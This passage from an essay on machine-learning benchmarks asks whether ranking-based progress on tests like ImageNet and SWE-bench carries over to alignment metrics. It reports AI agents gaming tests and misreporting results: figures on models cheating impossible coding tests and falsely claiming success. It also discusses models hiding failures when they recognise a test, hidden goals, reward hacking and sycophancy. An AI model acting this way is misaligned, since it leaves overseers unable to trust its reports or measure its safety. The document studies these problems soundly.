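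Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it shows when rankings should fail. In it, the order of models holds because one kind of skill decides every answer. If a model does well on these particular questions for some other reason, such as having seen them before, its rank on this test is weak evidence of its rank on the next one.

### ImageNot

The rebuilt test resembled the original as closely as its makers could manage. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) instead introduced a dataset of the same size that differs from ImageNet in almost every other way. It has 1,000 categories, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. The pictures come from a huge crawl of the web, and software chose them by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A neural network trained to tell the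 two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

They then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet in 2012 to designs that came out after the ImageNet contest ended. Since they knew what ranking to expect, they might have kept adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. To guard against this, they gave every model the same tuning budget and fixed in advance which settings they could change.

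Accuracy on ImageNot ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for the best model, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. The nine models ranked in the same order on both datasets. The best model's accuracy was about one and a half times AlexNet's on each, and the models' improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

Recht and colleagues ran finished models on new pictures, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt retrained each design, so Salaudeen and Hardt's result concerns methods. It also bears on the historical premise, because it suggests that little about ImageNet was special except its size and diversity. Earlier researchers had found that model rankings did not carry over cleanly to smaller, older datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that another large dataset could have led to the same improvements.

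The experiment shows that these nine designs would have scored as improvements on ImageNot, but not that researchers working on ImageNot would have invented them. All nine also became popular, and designs that did well on ImageNet but failed elsewhere were less likely to. Some of the scores are so close that the order may be partly luck. Salaudeen and Hardt also limit the finding to benchmarks used to compare methods, and warn against extending it to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

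According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a benchmark designer with a small budget and unreliable annotators does best to collect one label per example and spend any remaining money on more examples. This works for comparing models but not for measuring a model's true error rate, because a perfect model will score about 90% if a tenth of the labels are wrong.

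Rankings on ImageNet eventually became less informative. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the test images and compared models' scores under the old and new labels. The two scores rose together among the weaker half of the models but were less closely linked among the stronger half. Several models already agreed with the new labels better than the original labels did. Beyond that point, a higher score under the old labels may mean only that a model has learned their mistakes.

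### Why language models are a harder case

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Hardt argues this worked because rankings replicate, even though absolute scores do not. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, and thinks the field avoided the consequences of its habits mostly by luck.

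He doubts that benchmark gains will keep holding up on fresh tests. Developers train language models on large parts of the internet, so outsiders cannot know whether a model was trained on the test or something like it. A worse model may score higher because its training data included more of the test material. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared.

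Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty, because adding weaker models can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A ranks first with an average position of 1.33, and B ranks second with 1.67. Now add two weaker models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's positions are now 1, 1 and 4, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B leads with an average of 1.67 to A's 2.00, even though neither model has changed. A safety ranking that covers deception, sycophancy and several other failures could change in the same way.

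Hardt reports that models used to judge other models' answers favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with a few human labels, but when the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Developers also have reasons to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game in which a benchmark designer sets the rules and competing developers then respond. Each developer has a model of unknown quality and can raise its score by devoting part of post-training (the tuning after initial training on text) to the benchmark's tasks, a practice known in the field as benchmaxxing.

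Replacing a test when it is no longer useful, as Hendrycks suggested, may not be enough. Some researchers have tried dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep collecting questions that the latest models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on these benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its version passes tests that it cannot see. Some of the original problems were unclear or unfair, so OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 that passed the review as a more reliable measure, and scores on this set became standard in announcements of new models.

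In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

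- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The engineers looked only at problems that a strong model found difficult, so the rate across the whole set is probably much lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. A perfect programmer who failed all of those would score about 84%, slightly above the record at the time.

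OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material in training. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information from the software's release notes that it had seen in training. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score's six-month gain.

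The audit shows that some models saw some answers, but not how much each model gained. The rankings may therefore still be right where the gaps are large. They are harder to trust among leading models a point or two apart, because OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

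Contamination is a different failure from the one Blum and Hardt analysed. ImageNet researchers learned about the test only through scores, each of which reveals very little. A contaminated model was trained on the answers, so neither the Ladder nor a limit on submissions would have prevented the problem. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and tests that experts write privately.

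### Rankings and absolute levels

The ranking of methods has been the most reliable part of a benchmark result. It held on ImageNet because the test was large and measured a single task, and because the models had not trained on the answers. Differences of a point or less were never reliable. Absolute scores changed even when researchers followed the original procedure as closely as they could, and even on photographs of ordinary objects, where people largely agree on the right answer.

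For some alignment research, a ranking is enough. A researcher comparing two ways of training a model not to deceive its users needs to know which works better, and can measure the exact rate of deception later. This gives the transfer premise some support, provided that the models cannot have seen the test and the researcher repeats the comparison on new questions.

A decision about whether to release a model depends on its absolute score, not only its rank. Suppose that model A refuses 99% of harmful requests on a benchmark and model B refuses 98%, and that both score ten points lower on a fresh set of requests. A still ranks ahead of B, 89% to 88%, but it now complies with 11 harmful requests in every 100 instead of one. The comparison is also less useful, because A failed half as often as B on the first test and almost as often on the second.

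Measuring rare failures requires very large tests. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 30,000 requests in a row without a failure, and the result applies only to requests like those in the test. Building several fresh tests of different difficulty and reporting the range would at least show how uncertain the measured performance is. For the ImageNet models that range was 14 points, which is too wide to show that a model fails less than once in a thousand requests.

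## Why an alignment metric may fail where a capability metric worked

ImageNet's score was only a rough measure of how well a program sees, yet optimizing it improved computer vision for years. There are several theoretical reasons to doubt that a score for honesty would work as well. The first concerns the effect of optimizing any rough measure.

### Four ways a measure can break

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people use them for control. For example, a developer who wants good answers from a chatbot might reward long ones because longer answers have usually been better. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this collapse.

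| Variant | What goes wrong | With answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting on it also selects noise | The longest answers are better than average, but by less than their length suggests |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal only within the usual range | Beyond a few pages, extra length makes answers worse |
| Causal | Raising the measure does not raise the goal | Well-informed writers write more, but padding adds no information |
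| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | A writer pads a bad answer because the judge likes length |

The example is realistic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions models that learned to give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure, but it does the least damage. Let the true value $G$ and the noise $Z$ be independent and normally distributed around zero. An item with a measured score of $m$ then has an expected true value of

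$$m \times \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the goal does, an item that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone, and calls this the easiest variant to deal with because one can discount the score for noise. If measures failed only in this way, more optimization would always help, though by less than the increase in score. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the measure works well right up to the point where it fails.

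### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how this happens in language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring how far this proxy drifts from what people want requires asking people repeatedly, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used one large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those comparisons to serve as proxies.

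They then optimized against the proxies. In best-of-$n$ selection, a model writes $n$ answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the chosen ones move from what the model would normally write. A standard measure of that distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is $\text{KL} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$ here. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward followed the curve

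$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting point at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Taking $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ as an illustration:

| $d$ | Answers to choose from | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
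| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.1 |
| 10 | about $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 0 |

Nobody would generate 200 billion answers to one question, but the peak comes sooner with smaller reward models, because their $\beta$ is larger, and reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ does. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slightly different form, $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, and Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall there too. The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have thought the model was steadily improving.

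Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on selections among up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the proxy is applied to answers less and less like those it was trained on. The proxy score also rises faster than $\alpha d$, and they attribute this remaining part of the shortfall to regressional Goodhart.

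Gao and colleagues' analysis also suggests a remedy. If a developer collects fresh judgments and trains a new reward model $k$ times during reinforcement learning, their formula gives an extra gold reward of $\beta d \ln k$, or about 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$, $d = 5$ and four rounds. Retraining the reward model resembles Hendrycks's advice to replace a benchmark when it wears out. Gao and colleagues did not test the predicted gain, and fresh judgments leave the regressional part of the problem unchanged.

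Alignment is probably harder than the experiment suggests. The gold reward was the true goal by definition, so the results leave out any gap between what people say they prefer and what they really want. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### What later work has found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and decline in methods that have no separate reward model and instead train a model directly on people's choices between answers. Penalising long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

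Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of human judgment can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}.$$

More optimization helps until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$. Beyond that, the comparisons contain nothing further to exploit, and more optimization risks over-optimization. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful limit on $K$ by only about 0.7. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Their experiments, which again used a large model in place of people, clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to the data. For their smallest proxy, though, the results can't distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$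 from $\ln M$. In either case, an alignment metric built from human judgments improves slowly, while the compute available to optimize against it can grow much faster.

Optimizing a metric too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the metric's errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that in some cases the law doesn't hold at all, depending on how thick that tail is compared with the tail of the goal's distribution.

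Even rare scoring errors matter when a developer optimizes heavily against a metric. Suppose a bug in a scoring program wrongly gives full marks to one answer in 1,000. If a developer picks the best of 10 answers, there is a 1% chance that at least one triggers the bug. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. Once such an answer appears, the developer is selecting for the bug. If the answers that trigger it are of average quality, all the earlier gains disappear. If they are worse than average, the developer would have done better not to optimize.

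### Why imperfect capability metrics worked anyway

The natural reply is that every capability metric was a proxy too. ImageNet's top-5 rule counted an answer as correct if any one of five guesses matched the label, however absurd the other four, and the field still made progress. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting to a test set as a special case of Goodhart's law, yet the rebuilt ImageNet test in the previous section showed no sign that a decade of optimization had weakened the link between old scores and new ones.

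This reply is right about the past. ImageNet researchers were apparently still on the rising side of Gao and colleagues' curve. They chose among some thousands of designs, mostly by hand, which is mild optimization, and many of the label errors were unrelated to network design. Under those conditions, even a quite crude metric can be useful.

Researchers cannot tell from a metric alone whether improving it further still serves the goal. Gao and colleagues could tell because they had the gold reward, and Recht and colleagues found out by testing on newly labelled photographs. Alignment researchers need a similar check that is closer to the goal than their metric and practical enough to use occasionally. For some properties they have one. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests on a benchmark, for example, experts can write new requests and read the replies. But nobody has such a check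 for whether a model would deceive its developers once it could get away with it.

### Several metrics at once

Another common reply is that other metrics will reveal when a method games one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention in a footnote that using several metrics leads to similar dynamics. The earlier noise formula shows when extra metrics help. Suppose each metric is the true value plus an error, each error has the same variance as the true value, and a developer selects on the average of the metrics. The table gives the share of a selected gain that is real.

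| Number of metrics | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% |

Ten metrics are far better than one if their errors are unrelated, but if the errors are correlated, most of the benefit comes from the first few metrics and adding more never gets beyond 67%. Ten honesty tests that all use the same model to grade answers share that model's errors, so they belong in the right-hand column. In experiments by Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, combining several reward models likewise reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

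Metrics that nobody optimizes, such as the held-out benchmarks in Anthropic's automated research, are more useful than extra metrics in the average. They become less useful if a developer keeps discarding methods that fail them, but far more slowly than a score an agent can check thousands of times.

### A narrow sample under a broad name

Goodhart's law concerns metrics that start out good and get worse, but a metric can also be a poor measure of its subject from the start. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors, makes this criticism of capability benchmarks. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, with one holding only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

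"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares ImageNet and GLUE to a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. ImageNet's categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", and its makers took them from a dictionary-like database that others had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. GLUE's designers received 30 suggestions from colleagues and dropped some because of licences or awkward formats. Neither collection is based on a theory of what seeing or understanding language consists of. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the test may not measure the concept it is meant to measure.

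A benchmark named after honesty or safety could easily cover only part of it, because its makers will include the situations that are easy to write down and score. Raji and her co-authors also repeat a related complaint from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, which applies even more strongly to alignment. Accuracy of 80% might be good enough for telling species of iris apart, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs at least 99%. An average over many tasks treats a given percentage as if it meant the same thing on each of them.

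"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" credits ImageNet with making the deep learning movement possible, and GLUE with the first convincing demonstration of BERT. It recommends giving a benchmark a specific, practical task and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as audits, adversarial tests and analysis of individual errors. A benchmark of whether a model admits that it failed a coding task fits that advice much better than a benchmark of "alignment".

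Freiesleben and Zezulka compare a benchmark to an intelligence test, whose score means little until someone argues for an interpretation. They recommend that researchers state the claim they want to make, list the conditions under which the score would support it, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. A claim about progress in image classification can survive this process because there is evidence from other image collections, including from the ImageNot experiment. Researchers can partly support a claim about honesty by trying a method on other sets of questions.

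*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the stricter position that a high score on a fixed test cannot show how a system will behave when circumstances change. That is correct as a point of logic, but models' rankings on ImageNet held up on quite different pictures, so a fixed test can still be good evidence. For alignment, the change people worry about most is from a test to a situation in which the system has real power, and no one can safely sample that situation in advance.

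### Errors that reviewers do not catch

A wrong label in ImageNet is easy to find, because someone can look at the picture, see a strawberry and correct the label. Alignment failures can be much harder to find. Some are so rare that a test of ordinary size will miss them, and others appear only in circumstances nobody has created yet. A system may also hide a failure, for instance by behaving better when it recognises a test.

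*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this difference to argue against handing alignment research over to AI agents. According to the paper, capabilities research usually has a target that is easy to measure, so a team can hill-climb on it. In alignment, the real signal is whether a deployed model does something its developers did not intend, and nobody can safely deploy a powerful model just to find out. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how informative those proxies are.

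Bowkis and colleagues call that judgment a fuzzy task, as opposed to a crisp one such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgment on them is systematically wrong. People recognise a bus at once even though they can't define exactly what one looks like, but nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on the same correction, because a mistaken safety judgment may not come to light until a dangerous system has been released.

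Training research agents on human approval makes this worse. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training against the reviewers' verdicts removes those 80 and leaves the other 20, so the work now looks flawless to them. This is Goodhart's law with human approval as the proxy. Agents may also make mistakes that people would never think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for hidden goals as `scheming_test.py`, a file name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

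Studies that are each correct can together support a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model has no hidden goals. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each study has a one-in-five chance of missing hidden goals if the model has them. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten miss them is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption, and that assumption makes them miss the goals, the chance that all ten miss them is at least 5%, roughly half a million times higher. This is the correlated-metrics problem again, and AI agents are especially prone to it because many copies of one model share the same training and ways of reasoning.

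Bowkis and colleagues claim that such errors could go unnoticed, but they ran no experiments and don't estimate how often this would happen. They cite developers' published figures to support the premise that agents produce misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because code either works or doesn't, so the figures show that agents mislead, but not how often they do so where nobody can check.

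The contrast between measuring capability and measuring alignment is also less sharp for today's systems than for future ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write out their intentions while reasoning or deceive people clumsily. Sycophancy and reward hacking are visible, so researchers can count cases, correct the fault and count again. Some capabilities are also as hard to judge as any alignment property. Wei's example is a diet that would take years to test. The measurability premise therefore does not hold for some kinds of misalignment, chiefly those a capable system would have reason to conceal, but it may hold well for many others.

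### Measurable stand-ins

If researchers can't measure the property they care about, they can look for a similar one that they can measure. Wen and colleagues, for example, used weak supervisors in place of people. Bowkis and colleagues suggest other stand-ins. One is a task that a specialist can mark but a layperson can't, which lets researchers test whether a method of supervision helps the layperson. Another is a research project that finished after a model's training data ends, so people know the outcome but the training data doesn't include it.

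Skill on a stand-in task may not carry over to the real one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a good one. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. To check whether the skill carried over, someone would have to judge the new test, but people can't do that reliably, which is why a stand-in was needed. The alternative is to predict whether the skill will carry over using a theory of how AI systems generalize, but nobody has a good enough theory yet.

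Researchers have also proposed breaking a hard judgment into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides until the dispute narrows to one point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps as long as each smaller question is easier than the original. But they add that some of the smaller questions still require judgments on which experts disagree, and that existing methods don't combine uncertain answers well when those answers depend on each other.

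*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes efforts to improve models' scores on ten failures that public tests or automated audits can measure. It calls these scores only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and its experiments did not check whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks.

A stand-in task gives stronger evidence when a method fails on it than when a method succeeds. If a supervision method doesn't help laypeople judge work that specialists can check, it probably won't help anyone judge work that no one can check, so researchers can discard it with some confidence. Success shows only that the method can make up for a supervisor's lack of knowledge. In most stand-ins, the supervised system has no reason to hide anything, so success is weak evidence that the method would work on a system that does.

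## Whether safety benchmarks measure more than general capability

When a model's score on a safety benchmark rises, alignment researchers need to know whether the model became safer or only more capable. Hendrycks, Woodside and Duan raised this concern in 2022 but had not measured how often safety scores rise with capability. Hendrycks later did so with a team based mostly at the Center for AI Safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), compared dozens of models and found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined tracked general capability closely. "Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety.

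### Calculating a capabilities correlation

The method requires a single capability score for each model. Ren and colleagues collected every model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and sets of school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They normalized the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with a wide spread of scores would not dominate.

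They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If $B$ is the table of normalized scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the score for model $i$ is

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so this one component captures 70.8% of the variation in scores among the 26 chat models tested and 78.3% among 27 base models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions. The chat models' scores on this component ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for one of the largest Mixtral models.

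Finally, they reversed the scores on some safety benchmarks so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This compares only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on capability and its rank on safety, and there are $m$ models with no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

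Here is an invented example with four models, two capability benchmarks and three safety benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Fairness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | −1.5 | 40 | 72 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −1.1 | 45 | 78 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 0.6 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 85 | 2.0 | 65 | 75 | 50 |

Model D's mathematics score is 1.34 standard deviations above average, and its reading score is 1.46 above. Because there are only two benchmarks and they rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, at about 0.71 each. D's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (1.34 + 1.46), or about 2.0.

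The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D swap places. Their rank differences are 1 each and the others are 0, so the squares add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The same calculation gives 0 for fairness and −0.8 for resistance to flattery. A developer could therefore improve this truthfulness score just by building a bigger model, but that would probably make the model more prone to flattery.

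Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. These correlations were usually close to the correlations with capability, so their findings don't depend much on which 12 benchmarks they chose.

To judge what counts as a high correlation, they point out that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with general capability at about that level is no more distinct from it than the capability benchmarks are from one another. They treat any correlation below 0.40 as low.

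### The results by area

The table gives the capabilities correlation for some of the main benchmarks. For calibration, it gives the correlation with accuracy on the same questions.

| Area | What the benchmark tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench: 80 conversations that a language model grades | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena: users vote between two anonymous models | 0.62 | not tested |
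| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple-choice version | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS: judging everyday conduct | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Overseeing strong models | QuALITY: questions on long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Static robustness | ANLI: questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy on MMLU | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs: preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.32 |
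| Dynamic robustness | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Dynamic robustness | Resisting jailbreaks that another model refines | −0.43 | −0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Restricting weapons knowledge | WMDP: not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.93 |

Of the benchmarks in the study, the two preference benchmarks come closest to testing alignment as developers usually practise it, and scores on both correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues explain that people like intelligent assistants, so a model that pleases them more may just be more competent. But neither benchmark tests whether a model would behave well with nobody watching, so these results provide little evidence about that.

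More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing in ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, but they did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that measures power-seeking and harm to other characters. For chat models, the correlations between capability and performance on MACHIAVELLI were around −0.5. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of knowledge tend to measure capability and benchmarks of behaviour tend not to, though they warn researchers to check every case.

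The same contrast appears between static and dynamic attacks. Better models eventually find a fixed set of tricky questions easy. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and paraphrases to GLUE questions to mislead models, had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, about the same as ordinary GLUE's 0.62. Among image models, accuracy on a fixed collection of confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, whereas resistance to small pixel changes computed to fool each model had a correlation of −0.42.

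A benchmark that has a strong negative correlation with capability is still not independent of it. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which lower scores count as safer, so a model that knows less biology looks safer, and a developer could get an excellent result by training a worse model. Researchers who optimize for such a benchmark therefore need to measure general ability too, and look for methods that remove the dangerous knowledge with little other loss.

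The jailbreak results depend heavily on the kind of model. More capable base models were much easier to get harmful answers from, but this relationship was far weaker among chat models, probably because developers train chat models to refuse, some more thoroughly than others. The bias results are even less stable, since the correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and capability changes sign between the two groups.

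Some of the weaker correlations may be noise. With 26 independent models, chance would produce a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in 20, so the data can't show whether the weaker relationships are positive or negative. The models also weren't independent, since eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The high correlations are much too large to be due to chance.

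### How the choice of metric changes the answer

Two metrics for the same property can have very different correlations with capability. Calibration is the clearest case. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model's chosen answers, let $c$ be its stated confidence and $p_c$ the share of those answers that are correct. The score then splits into two parts:

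$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right].$$

Only the left-hand part measures calibration. The other part is small whenever the model is very accurate.

Suppose one model always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Another model always says it is 99% sure but is right 95% of the time, so it makes five times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies. Its Brier score is 0.0016 + 0.0475, or about 0.05. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it answers more questions correctly. In the data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of the first term alone, which measures calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20.

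In one version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers. If a judge scores only whether the answers are true, the score's correlation with capability among chat models is 0.33. If the score also accounts for how often the answers are informative, the correlation rises to 0.73. Scoring only truth lets a model do well by avoiding the question, because "I have no comment" counts as true. A benchmark designer who simply minimized the correlation with capability would therefore choose the worse test.

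Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing.

A researcher could avoid much of this problem by testing safety methods on one fixed model and checking that its capabilities stay the same. Even if truthfulness and capability are highly correlated across models, a method that makes one model more truthful may not work by making it more capable. Ren and colleagues reply that such norms rarely last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on whether image classifiers withstand blur and noise used metrics that corrected for ordinary accuracy, but later work drifted away from them. Winogender's makers warned about good scores on the test, and its correlation with capability is 0.76. Google DeepMind has reported another bias test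 as evidence of safety, although its makers intended it only as a comparison, and its correlation with capability is 0.77.

This reply matters more for public claims than for research. A company announcing a new model usually compares it with older and smaller models, so readers can easily mistake a capability gain for a safety gain. Researchers comparing two training methods can hold the model fixed, and they have good reason to.

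### The bitter lesson for safety research

A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, argues that capability rises reliably with compute and developers will keep using more of it, so any safety property that rises with capability will improve whether or not safety researchers work on it. They should therefore leave such properties to capabilities researchers and work on problems that scale doesn't solve, such as jailbreaks, or makes worse, such as dangerous knowledge. The post calls such progress "differential" because it makes AI safer than it would have become anyway.

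According to the post, if AI systems begin to automate AI research, progress may become very fast and safety researchers may have little compute. Spending that compute on goals that amount to making models smarter would then be a serious waste.

The paper also proposes that the best safety techniques are those that make a safety property start to improve with scale. If a new training method makes models harder to jailbreak as they get larger, the correlation between robustness and capability will rise, and researchers can move to another problem. A high correlation may therefore mean either that a benchmark never measured safety or that researchers have already solved the safety problem it measures.

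A high correlation with general capability is ambiguous in another way. The benchmark may measure a real safety property that improves as models learn more, in which case the advice to work on something else is sound. Or it may miss that property and measure knowledge instead. For instance, scores on a truthfulness test may rise only because larger models know more facts, while the models are still just as willing to lie. The safety problem then remains, and researchers need a better benchmark. The post acknowledges this in a footnote. For truthfulness, it recommends separating honesty and calibration from accuracy and building benchmarks for those two.

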